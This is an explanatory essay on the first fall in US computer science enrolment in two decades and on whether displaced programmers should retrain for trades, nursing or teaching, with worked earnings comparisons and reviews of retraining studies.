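The economist Jacob Light used records of more than 50 million course sections to identify the first fall in US computer science enrolment in about two decades, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. He treats the fall as a warning sign, but not as proof that AI is responsible.

For graduate programmes, other causes may well matter more. International students make up more than half of new master's students in some computing departments, and the Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely reasons for the decline. The number of international graduate students across all subjects fell by 15 percent in autumn 2026 (Alonso, 2026, *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026*). New limits on student loans for graduate degrees also took effect that year. Graduate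 programmes in other sciences shrank too, and the number of new full-time graduate students across science, engineering and health fell by about 10 percent between 2024 and 2025 (Quinn, 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*).

Visas explain much less of the fall among undergraduates. In the Computing Research Association's survey, 13 percent of computer science undergraduates came from abroad. If their number had fallen by 9 percent, as it did for international students at all levels, total undergraduate enrolment in the subject would have dropped by only about 1.2 percent.

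Universities can also limit the number of places. According to California Magazine, such a limit caused the decline at Berkeley, not a lack of interest. But these limits cannot explain why fewer high school students take the programming exam.

The weak job market gave students reason to hesitate over studying computer science, whether AI, interest rates or over-hiring had caused it. They could see technology layoffs and hear of graduates who had sent out hundreds of applications. Some of their fear may be exaggerated. *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends* (Opperman, 2025) quotes Szymon Rusinkiewicz, chair of Princeton's computer science department, as saying that the perception that AI is coming for students' jobs "doesn't quite match reality". He has an interest in attracting students, but even an exaggerated fear can deter them.

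### The cobweb model

Hannah, the hypothetical graduate in the clothes shop, enrolled in 2022, when companies were competing for programmers, and graduated in 2026, after that competition had ended. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman described this problem in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). In his model, students choose a subject based on what its graduates currently earn, then enter the market four years later with everyone who made the same choice. High pay leads to a surplus of graduates, the surplus lowers pay, and low pay leads to a shortage.

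Suppose starting pay depends only on the number of people graduating that year, and the number graduating depends only on starting pay four years earlier. With pay in thousands of dollars and graduates in thousands:

starting pay = 150 − graduates

graduates four years later = 0.8 × starting pay − 30

This market is in balance with 50,000 graduates a year who start on $100,000. Now suppose a boom has drawn in too many students, and 60,000 graduate in 2026:

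| Year | Graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60,000 | $90,000 |
| 2030 | 42,000 | $108,000 |
| 2034 | 56,400 | $93,600 |
| 2038 | 44,880 | $105,120 |

The students who stayed away in 2026 because pay was low missed the best year in the table. Each swing is four fifths as large as the one before because a $1,000 change in pay changes the number of students by 800. If it changed the number by more than 1,000, the swings would grow.

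Ryoo and Rosen (2004) disputed this account in *The Engineering Labor Market*, arguing that engineering students respond to the earnings they expect over a whole career, not just to this year's starting pay. In the example, a student in 2026 who noticed her classmates leaving would expect few graduates and high pay in 2030, so she would stay. If enough students reasoned this way, the cycle would largely disappear. Surpluses and shortages would then occur only when demand changed in ways students could not have foreseen.

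Computer science enrolment after the dot-com collapse fits Freeman's model better than a model in which students forecast well. The number of new computer science majors at US universities with doctoral programmes fell from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in autumn 2007, according to Schaffhauser's *Further Declines in Computer Science, but Turnaround May Be on the Horizon* (2008). BestHub's *Is AI Triggering the Third Major Decline in Computer Science Majors?* reports that the technology industry had recovered by 2004, so students stayed away for about three years after the recovery.

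But students in those years also feared that companies would move software jobs to India. They may have been looking ahead, as Ryoo and Rosen supposed, but forecast badly. Enrolment figures alone don't show whether students ignored the future or misjudged it. Flash developers forecast better, but Apple's announcement had given them an unusually clear signal.

### Forecasts and the value of a degree

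Students planning their careers need a forecast of what AI will do, but forecasts differ widely. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. A student who started college in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, at the end of that period.

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 50 percent and the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent.

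The return on the hypothetical degree from earlier, which costs $200,000 and adds $25,000 a year to a graduate's pay, depends heavily on which forecast is used. If Dwarkesh Patel is right and the extra pay disappears as soon as AI matches the experts, a student who graduates in 2030 loses nearly everything she spent on the degree.

A rough calculation based on Erdil's estimates might assign a 20 percent chance to the premium vanishing by graduation, 30 percent to it lasting five years and 50 percent to it lasting twenty. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the premium would be worth nothing in the first case, about $111,000 in the second and about $340,000 in the third. The weighted average is about $203,000, so she would roughly break even on average but have a 50 percent chance of losing money.

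Both calculations assume that pay falls as soon as AI becomes capable enough, although employers take time to adopt technology. They also compare a computer science degree with no degree. If AI matches experts in every field at the same time, accountants and lawyers will be in the same position as programmers. That forecast gives a student reason to question four years of expensive study, but little reason to prefer accounting to computer science. To choose between subjects, she needs to know which kinds of work AI will take over last.

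Forecasts also change faster than students can change their plans. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A student who had enrolled because of that view would have seen it change before the end of her first year. She may be better off with a choice she can revise, such as a broad first year or a subject that leads to several occupations, than with the choice that best fits one forecast.

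### Experiments with labour market information

To find out what changes students' minds, researchers give information to randomly chosen students and compare their plans with those of students who did not receive it. They cannot learn this from enrolment trends, because news about jobs reaches everyone at the same time.

Ersoy and Speer (2022), in *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice*, gave students facts about many aspects of different majors. Students were drawn to a major when they learned that its graduates were more likely to have jobs, but learning what its graduates earned had no effect. This could help explain why computer science is losing students, since its recent graduates have high pay but also high unemployment.

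American first-year students also greatly overestimate how many graduates of a major end up in the job they associate with it, such as journalist for journalism majors (Conlon and Patel, 2023, *What Jobs Come to Mind?*). Correcting this belief changed which majors students intended to choose and, on weaker evidence, which courses they took. Students may likewise think of computer science as training for one threatened job, though this would be less of an error than it is for journalism. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that the overwhelming majority of young computer science graduates work in computer and mathematical occupations, and that this share had fallen by less than a percentage point since before the pandemic.

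*ChatGPT and the Labor Market* (Huseynov, 2023) reports an early experiment on how news about AI affects students' salary expectations. Huseynov recruited 716 US students online in spring 2023 and asked them to estimate the chance that their starting salary would exceed $59,600, the median for graduates. Half of them then read optimistic passages from a magazine article about ChatGPT and work, while the other half read pessimistic passages from the same article. Afterward, all the students estimated the chance again.

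The pessimistic passages lowered students' estimates of their own chances by about 10 percent on average, and the optimistic ones by about 4 percent. Yet neither group changed the salary it expected. Huseynov suggests that students did not know how news about AI should affect their salary expectations. Students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics responded about equally to good and bad news, while the rest responded more strongly to bad news. Coding students in 2023 may have seen AI mainly as a tool.

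Only the difference between the groups, about 6 percentage points, is clearly an effect of the passages. Every student read about AI, so there was no control group to show how much answers change when people are asked the same question twice. The session took about four minutes and measured beliefs rather than choices of subject.

Larger experiments are in preparation. *Adapting to AI* will give undergraduates at a large US state university information about how generative AI has changed various occupations, then link their answers to university records to show whether they actually change majors. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, plan to give similar information to randomly chosen classrooms of Chinese high school students before they apply to university.

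### Whether pessimism could cause a shortage of engineers

A shortage of experienced engineers would take years to develop. Someone who decides against computer science in 2026 would have graduated in 2030 and had five years of experience by 2035. Until about 2029, most graduates will have started their degrees before or near the enrollment peak.

Even then, the number of experienced engineers would change slowly. Suppose a country has 1,000 of them and each works for 30 years, so about 33 retire each year and newcomers replace them. If 20 percent fewer newcomers arrive for five years, the country ends up with 33 fewer experienced engineers, or about 3 percent. If the shortfall lasts twenty years, the country has 133 fewer, or about 13 percent.

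For now, the shortage of junior jobs does more than the shortage of students to limit how many people gain experience. If 100 graduates compete for 70 junior jobs, a fall to 80 graduates still leaves 70 who gain experience, and each graduate has a better chance of finding a job. Enrolment would become the limit only if there were fewer graduates than junior jobs, either because students kept leaving or because companies started hiring juniors again. Some small departments could reach that point soon. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch (2026).

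Employers could also recruit from related fields. Electrical engineers and data scientists learn to program, and AI tools make it easier for them to write software without a computer science degree. They would still need years of practice to replace someone who understands a large company's systems, so they could fill a shortage of junior engineers faster than a shortage of senior ones.

Whether today's students are overreacting depends mostly on future demand. In the cobweb example, demand stays constant, and the 42,000 people who graduate in 2030 are too few, so they start on $108,000. Now suppose AI permanently lowers what employers will pay by $20,000, whatever the number of graduates. The same 42,000 people would start on $88,000, and the market would be almost in balance, because it would settle at about 41,000 graduates. The students who turned away from the field in 2026 would then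 have reduced the number of graduates by about the right amount, even if they considered only that year's job market.

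## Retraining from programming into the skilled trades

A programmer who loses her job at 35 has already paid for her training, unlike a student who can still choose another subject. Many people will tell her to learn a trade. More young Americans are entering the skilled trades, but nobody has counted how many of them were programmers. For a laid-off developer, continuing to look for software work usually pays better than a trade unless her chance of finding it is below about one in five. High union wages can make a trade pay better even when her chance is above that.

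### How many people have moved

*Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that there is very little research on how many people retrain because of AI. The best available figures count everyone who enters a trade, whatever their reason. The number of people aged 24 and under in registered apprenticeships, which combine paid work with classes, rose by 20 percent between 2022 and 2024, but few people that young have had time for a programming career.

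Enrolment at public two-year colleges with a strong vocational focus rose by nearly 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to Deseret News' *A good job you probably don’t want* (2026). Part of this rise was probably recovery from the pandemic. Marketplace's *AI is pushing young people toward the trades* (2025) reports a rise of almost 20 percent since 2020. If both figures cover the same colleges, enrolment fell by about a seventh between 2020 and 2022.

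Enrollment growth at these colleges slowed to 2.8 percent, or 24,000 students, in spring 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). Michelle Van Noy, who directs an education and employment research centre at Rutgers University, told Deseret News that interest in trade programmes is real but some of the news coverage overstates it.

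Some of the growth also began long before AI coding tools. Washington State had 8,900 apprentices in 2014 and more than 15,900 about a decade later, according to KUOW's *As AI threatens white-collar jobs, Washington trade schools are booming*. A state spokesperson said government funding had helped apprenticeship programmes grow.

Quartz's *AI can write code, but it can't fix an air conditioner* reports that Google searches for "trade school for adults" more than doubled after early 2023, but the trades' share of US employment stayed at about 13 percent. The article guesses that for every office worker who switches to a trade, hundreds only daydream about it.

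The career changers in these news reports generally come from outside software. Jonathan Sterling, whom Quartz interviewed, was a 46-year-old property executive who had overseen website projects. After a layoff in 2024, he paid $2,700 for an eight-week course in heating and air conditioning. Brendan Hancock, a 40-year-old with an English degree, trained as an electrician in Washington State. Nizier Lawrence left college in New York after three years to train as an electrician, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Job Forever* (2026).

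Better-known stories about displaced programmers end in low-paid work rather than a trade. *Software engineer lost his $150K-a-year job to AI* (Fore, 2025) describes Shawn K, an engineer who applied for 800 jobs without success and turned to delivering food while living in a trailer. Henry Jones, an apprentice electrician, told KUOW that many of his friends who had been sure they could become programmers "are baristas now". These are only anecdotes, but they fit how people enter the two kinds of work. Someone who needs money can start delivering food within days, while an apprenticeship may take applications once a year.

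### Becoming an electrician

An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice, working full-time under qualified electricians and attending classes. Applicants generally need a high school diploma and some algebra, and many programmes require an aptitude test and an interview. A programmer should manage the mathematics easily but may struggle to get a place. One training centre near Seattle expected up to 2,800 applications in a year, and most programmes in Washington State accept applicants only when a job is guaranteed for them. In 2025, a union programme in Detroit took applications for just five days in June.

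The Detroit programme lasts five years and pays $22 an hour at the start and more than $50 by graduation, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Trade Up* (2025). Most electricians earn less than $50 an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put their median pay at $62,350 a year in May 2024. In Ohio, people who completed apprenticeships in early 2024 earned an average of $31.98 an hour, according to Axios' *More Ohioans embracing skilled trades* (2024). That average covers all occupations, but most of the state's apprentices were in construction or electrical work.

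| | Hourly pay | Full-time year |
|---|---|---|
| New apprentice electrician, Detroit | $22 | $45,760 |
| Newly qualified electrician, Detroit | $50 | $104,000 |
| People completing any apprenticeship, Ohio | $31.98 | $66,500 |
| Median electrician, United States | about $30 | $62,350 |

Most states require electricians to hold a licence. To get one, an apprentice typically has to complete several thousand hours of supervised work and pass an exam on the electrical code. The rules differ between states, so an electrician who moves may have to apply again.

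Studies of US apprenticeship records have generally found that fewer than half of apprentices finish. Some leave for a better job, but leaving often means giving up a qualified electrician's wage.

The work is also physically hard. Fortune (2026) describes how electricians may pull cable through mud or work in extreme heat or cold. On large construction sites, workers can put in long hours before a deadline, then go weeks without work or have to move to the next project. Someone who has worked at a desk for fifteen years may find this harder than an 18-year-old does.

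Deseret News followed Abbey Carlson, a 28-year-old welder near Kansas City who earns $26 an hour and has burn scars on her left arm. She values the reliable pay and enjoys much of the work, but has had to report sexual harassment and worries about ending up with a limp like some of her older colleagues. She calls welding "a guaranteed job", though probably not one people want.

### A ten-year comparison

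Consider a hypothetical developer who has just lost her job. She can start an apprenticeship now, which pays $45,000 a year for four years and $65,000 a year afterwards. Or she can spend a year looking for software work without pay. At the end of that year, she has a probability p of getting a software job at $120,000, and otherwise takes another job at $50,000. Over ten years, she can expect to earn:

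trade = 4 × 45,000 + 6 × 65,000 = $570,000

staying = 9 × (120,000p + 50,000(1 − p)) = $450,000 + $630,000p

Staying pays more on average if p is greater than 120,000 / 630,000, or about 19 percent. The threshold is low because she ends the ten years with $510,000 more than an electrician if she gets a software job, and $120,000 less if she doesn't. Discounting future earnings by 4 percent a year hardly changes the result.

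Searching for a software job looks slightly better with official pay figures. In May 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay at $133,080 for software developers and $49,500 for all workers. The table's second and third rows use these figures. The second row assumes an apprentice earns 70 percent of the median electrician's pay for four years. The third uses the Detroit wages and assumes they rise in equal steps.

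| Figures used | Trade, ten years | Software pay | Staying pays more if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figures | $570,000 | $120,000 | 19% |
| National medians | $549,000 | $133,080 | 14% |
| Detroit union wages | $865,000 | $133,080 | 56% |

Replacing the median with the more recent average for developers, $148,100 in May 2025, lowers the second threshold to 12 percent.

The choice therefore depends as much on which trade job a developer can get as on her prospects in software. If she gets a place in a programme like Detroit's and can count on steady work afterwards, she should stop looking for software work unless she is more likely than not to find it. If local trade wages are closer to the national median, even a small chance of a software job is worth pursuing.

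Nobody can look up p for a particular person. Between 2008 and 2014, Americans who had been unemployed for a year had a 10 percent chance of finding work each month. At that rate, about 72 percent would find a job within another year, but this includes jobs of every kind, so the figure for software jobs alone would be lower. Most experienced developers probably have a chance well above 19 percent, since unemployment among technology workers is still below the national rate. A graduate who has sent out hundreds of applications without getting an interview has less reason to expect a chance that high.

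The chance of dropping out makes entering a trade less attractive. If half of apprentices leave after two years and then earn $50,000 a year, average earnings over the ten years for people who start an apprenticeship fall from $570,000 to $530,000. The threshold falls from 19 to about 13 percent.

Hannah, the hypothetical graduate in the clothes shop, can keep working while she applies, so she earns money during the year of searching. But a beginner's software job pays less, and the median for young computer science graduates is $87,000. If the shop pays her $35,000 for that year and her other options are the same as the developer's, she needs a 26 percent chance of a software job for the search to pay more.

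### Savings, age and the length of a career

If p is 30 percent, the developer can expect to earn $639,000 by staying, $69,000 more than in the trade. But that figure is an average, and she has a 70 percent chance of ending up $120,000 behind. She may reasonably take that risk if she has a year's expenses in the bank. If she has only two months' savings and rent to pay, she can't finish the search, so staying isn't an option for her despite the higher average.

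Retraining also takes savings. In *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of This*, Wangers (2026) argues that telling displaced office workers to learn a trade ignores the financial and emotional strain of changing careers. A developer who earned $120,000 may have a mortgage that an apprentice's $45,000 cannot cover. Most developers are better prepared for this drop in income than other workers, since Manning and Aguirre give web developers and software testers high scores for ability to cope with job loss, partly because of their savings.

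Age has a modest effect on the financial threshold, which is 16 percent with five years left to work and 21 percent with thirty. A longer remaining career allows more years at an electrician's full pay, but also more years in software for a developer who stays. Age matters more for other reasons, such as whether a worker's knees will last and whether an employer will train someone who is 55.

The length of a career matters far more if the software job is temporary. Suppose AI agents take over the developer's new job after five years and she earns $50,000 from then on. Over ten years, staying in software pays more only if p, her chance of getting the software job, exceeds 34 percent. Over thirty years, the trade pays more even if she is certain to get that job. A young developer who expects programming to disappear within a few years therefore has a much stronger financial case for leaving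 than an older one who expects the same.

Comparisons of lifetime earnings by education do not settle whether a developer with a degree should retrain, because she has the degree whichever path she takes. Jay Plasman, a researcher who spoke to WOSU (2026), said that people with bachelor's degrees still earn more on average over a lifetime than people with no education beyond school. Matt Sigelman, who runs the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research centre, told Deseret News that the best-paid fifth of people who skipped college earn more than the median graduate, and that many of them started in a trade. However, a developer who retrains cannot assume that she would be among the best-paid fifth of tradespeople.

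### The value of waiting

The ten-year comparison treats the choice as final, but returning to software from a trade is harder than entering a trade later. A developer who spends a year looking for a software job can still apply for an apprenticeship. An electrician who has been away from software for four years would have missed several generations of AI coding tools, and an employer's screening software might reject her because her latest job was in construction.

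When one choice is hard to reverse and the other is not, postponing the irreversible one has a value that a simple average misses. If the developer's search fails, she does not have to take the $50,000 job for nine years. She can start the apprenticeship in the second year and earn $505,000 by the end of the tenth. Staying is then worth

505,000p̄ + 1,080,000p

where p̄ is 1 − p, the chance that the search fails. This exceeds $570,000 if p is greater than about 11 percent, compared with 19 percent when she had no second chance. With p at 15 percent, for example, she should start the apprenticeship now if the choice is final, but search for a year first if it is not.

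Waiting costs her $65,000, the value of one year as a qualified electrician, so it is worthwhile only if she has a real chance of finding a job during the year or learns something from it. A developer who keeps sending the same applications to the same kinds of companies may learn little. Waiting costs more if she misses the week when a local programme takes applications, or if many others apply a year later.

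She can avoid part of this cost by applying for apprenticeships while she looks for software work and deciding when she has an offer. A short course like Sterling's also lets her find out, without spending much time or money, whether she can stand the work. Sterling planned to stay in the field only until he had gained credibility, then move into management, so his earlier experience may keep some of its value.

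### What evaluations of retraining have found

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of retraining and AI. It is based on records of more than 1.6 million periods of training from 2012 to 2023 under the main US workforce programme, which pays for courses in subjects such as nursing and data analysis. Laid-off programmers can qualify for the programme.

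Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with a similar person who had asked the same service for help but received only job search assistance. Comparing trainees with the unemployed in general could exaggerate the benefits of training, because people who sign up for it may be more motivated. Caseworkers decide who gets training, which makes the comparison fairer, though they don't choose at random. The researchers also took account of the year and the AI exposure of each person's old job when matching.

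Trainees from occupations with high AI exposure earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched comparison workers. This gain was about 25 percent smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for another highly exposed job gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than those who pursued more general skills.

Hyman and colleagues later extended the data to 2024 and found that gains for people from exposed occupations had grown from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations. This supports leaving exposed work, but it does not show that the trades are the best destination, since less exposed occupations include many other jobs.

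The figures are also averages among people who found work. The first version of the study included only trainees with earnings in all three quarters before and all three quarters after the programme, so it left out anyone who trained and stayed unemployed. It also required a recorded occupation for each person, which local offices had entered for only 22 percent of training periods. Three quarters is too short to show whether a gain lasts.

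The average trainee had earned about $40,000 a year, far less than a highly paid programmer, so an extra $5,900 was a rise of about 15 percent. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI took your job* that she would not generalise from this group to everyone. With the same gain, a developer who used to earn $120,000 and would otherwise take a $50,000 job might earn about $56,000 after training, still less than half her old salary.

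Trade programmes with impressive results have the same problem. Quartz reports that graduates of programmes run by JVS, a nonprofit in the San Francisco area, increase their income from about $31,000 to more than $63,000 within two years. For most developers, $63,000 would be a large pay cut.

Hyman and colleagues also ranked occupations by how often their workers moved into jobs that were both better paid and more exposed to AI. Three broad groups had a positive score: computing and mathematics; law; and arts, design and media. Programmers may therefore be an exception to the finding that people do better by avoiding exposed work. But many of these moves happened before AI agents could carry out whole software tasks, so the jobs programmers moved into may be less safe now.

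In the first version of the study, the gains came mostly from years when employers were hiring eagerly. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps more when companies are short of staff and consider people they would usually reject. Hiring in the United States was slow in 2026, so new trainees may gain less than trainees in 2022 did.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, an older US programme, paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for people who had lost their jobs because of foreign competition. In an official evaluation published in 2012, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Participants earned much less at first, partly because they were in training, and they still earned less four years after losing their jobs.

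Benjamin Hyman found better results in a 2018 study of the same programme, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. Workers could not choose their investigator, so Hyman compared people who qualified because they got a lenient one with similar people who did not qualify. Those who qualified earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period their annual earnings were no longer higher.

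Most people in the programme came from manufacturing, and many had no degree. Their experience is a warning for programmers mainly about the timing of losses and gains. Someone who leaves work to retrain loses income immediately, and an evaluation that stops after one year or four can miss a gain that comes later, or miss that an early gain disappears. Apprentices avoid much of the early loss because they earn while they train, but they need to be able to live on the pay.

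### How safe the trades are

People usually cite forecasts of job openings as evidence that a trade is a safe choice. *‘A very leaky pipeline’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report by Jobs for the Future and the Burning Glass Institute that predicts 1.7 million openings in the skilled trades every year through 2035. Nearly a quarter of skilled trades workers are 55 or older, and only 11 percent are under 25.

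The forecast includes only 600,000 new jobs over the whole period, which is growth of about 3 percent in a workforce of about 18 million. Nearly all the other openings arise because someone has left a job. Many of these workers retire, but others are young people who try a trade and give it up. If three welders in a row leave the same job within a year, they create three openings, though the factory never needs more than one welder. A large number of openings can therefore indicate hard or disappointing work as well as opportunity.

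Low status also keeps people out of the trades. Deko Idekoba, chief executive of the job site Indeed, said that American parents do not tell their children to become plumbers or electricians (Stoller, 2026, *The status problem behind the skilled-trades gap*). People who do not mind the low status benefit, because fewer competitors mean higher wages. But status may matter a great deal to a programmer who has built her identity around a prestigious skill.

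Some of the current demand comes from AI, because the data centres that run AI models need many electricians. Fore (2026), in *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat*, describes the shortage as a danger to data centre construction. According to Indeed's figures, manual jobs in data centres offer 42 percent more per hour than other postings, though some of that difference may come from the type and location of the jobs.

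Electricians who rely on data centre construction depend on the same industry as programmers. If companies lose confidence in AI and stop building, these electricians lose work just as demand for programmers might recover. If AI succeeds, construction could continue for years, but a finished data centre needs far fewer electricians than one under construction. Repairing wiring in homes and hospitals is steadier work but usually pays less than the best construction jobs.

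The trades could also become crowded. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts about 81,000 openings a year for electricians. If 5 percent of the 1.69 million software developers in its wage survey tried to become electricians, about 84,000 people would join those already competing for these openings. Pay might not fall at first, because apprenticeship programmes limit how many people they admit, but many applicants would wait years or never get in. A large loss of office jobs would also reduce demand for tradespeople, since office workers are among the people who pay for new kitchens and air conditioning.

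Robots have so far taken over parts of trade work rather than whole jobs. They can already mark out building sites and take precise measurements, while AI answers phones and sends technicians to customers, according to Axios' *Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan* (2026). Chris Power, who runs the manufacturer Hadrian, told Fortune (2026) that his company had begun automating some of its welding for the US Navy but still could not find enough welders. Factories have used welding robots since the 1960s without a large fall in demand for welders.

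That history is only moderately reassuring, because the older robots repeated the same movements in a fixed place. A robot that can learn a new task from instructions could do far more. Such robots would probably be used first in factories and new buildings, where the parts are uniform, and have more trouble in a hundred-year-old house whose wiring matches no plan. A programmer who wants a durable trade may therefore be safer in repairs than in factory welding.

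AI could also reduce tradespeople's pay even without robots. In Autor and Thompson's theory, pay falls when a machine takes over the hardest part of a job and lets less skilled people do the rest. An AI tool that diagnoses a broken heating system from a video could let someone with a few weeks' training repair it. Licensing laws would slow this for electricians, but not for every trade.

Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes research that gives some support to people who prefer manual work. The researchers studied nearly 200 years of inventions and found that technology mostly replaced manual tasks until about the mid-twentieth century and has increasingly replaced mental ones since. Their model predicts that AI will continue this shift away from office work over the next five to ten years. But someone who starts an apprenticeship in 2027 will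 qualify in about 2031 and may want to work until 2055, so the forecast covers only the beginning of their career.

Even people who promote the trades no longer promise permanent job security. In *Skilled trades leaders admit ‘nothing is future-proof’*, Fore (2026) reports that leaders at Ford and the workwear company Carhartt expect AI to assist manual workers rather than replace them, though both companies benefit when more people enter the trades.

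### Nursing, teaching and other technical work

Nursing may pay a former programmer better than a trade. The median registered nurse in the United States earned $93,600 in May 2024. Someone with a degree in another subject can often qualify in about two years, including prerequisite science courses. If she earns nothing during those two years, pays $50,000 in fees and then earns the median for eight years, she ends up with about $699,000, compared with $549,000 for the median electrician. But she needs enough savings for two years of study, while an apprentice earns a wage from the first day. Nursing is also physically tiring and involves night shifts, so it does not suit everyone who wants to avoid construction work.

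Teaching makes more direct use of a degree than the trades do. Many US states allow graduates to teach while they complete their training, so a former programmer can start on a teacher's salary without spending several years as an apprentice. Schoolteachers and electricians have similar median pay. Yoder reports that enrolment at Teach for America, which places graduates in schools, rose by 43 percent between 2022 and 2025. Yoder also reports that applications to the training company Teachers of Tomorrow rose by 30 percent in 2026. Many of the company's new trainees said they had feared that AI would eliminate their previous jobs.

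Jobs closer to software usually require less retraining. One possibility is programming the controllers that run factory machines, which combines code with equipment that someone has to inspect in person. A developer who tries this can return to ordinary software work more easily than one who has spent four years wiring houses.
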